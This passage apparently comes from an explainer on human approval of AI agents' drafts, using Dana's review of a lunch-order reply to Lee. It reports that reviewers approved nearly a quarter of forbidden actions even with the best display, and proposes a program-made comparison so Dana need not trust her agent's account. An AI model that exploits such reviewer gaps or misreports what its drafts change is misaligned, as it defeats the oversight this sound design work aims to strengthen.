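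| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions. At 33 seconds each, Dana would need 55 minutes to review 100 drafts and about 8 minutes to review 15.

For the lunch order, a useful display would put Lee's original wording next to the draft and point out what has changed:

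```
Lee wrote:      "provided that you confirm the numbers by 7 May"
Your reply:     "We accept, final numbers on Monday 10 May"
Changed term:   numbers due 7 May -> 10 May
If you send:    Lee may treat the order as agreed, and may
                charge a cancellation fee after 7 May
Reply needed:   by Friday 7 May
```

An ordinary program can copy Lee's words and compare the dates, so Dana doesn't have to rely on her agent's account of the offer. If she approves the draft, it will normally bind her even if she hasn't read Lee's words or the comparison.

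Human review can itself cause a missed deadline. If Dana's agent drafts a correct confirmation on Friday afternoon and she doesn't open the queue until Monday, the reply reaches Lee three days late. The agent should therefore alert her separately when a held draft is about to miss a deadline, and Lee's agent could send a reminder before the fee takes effect.
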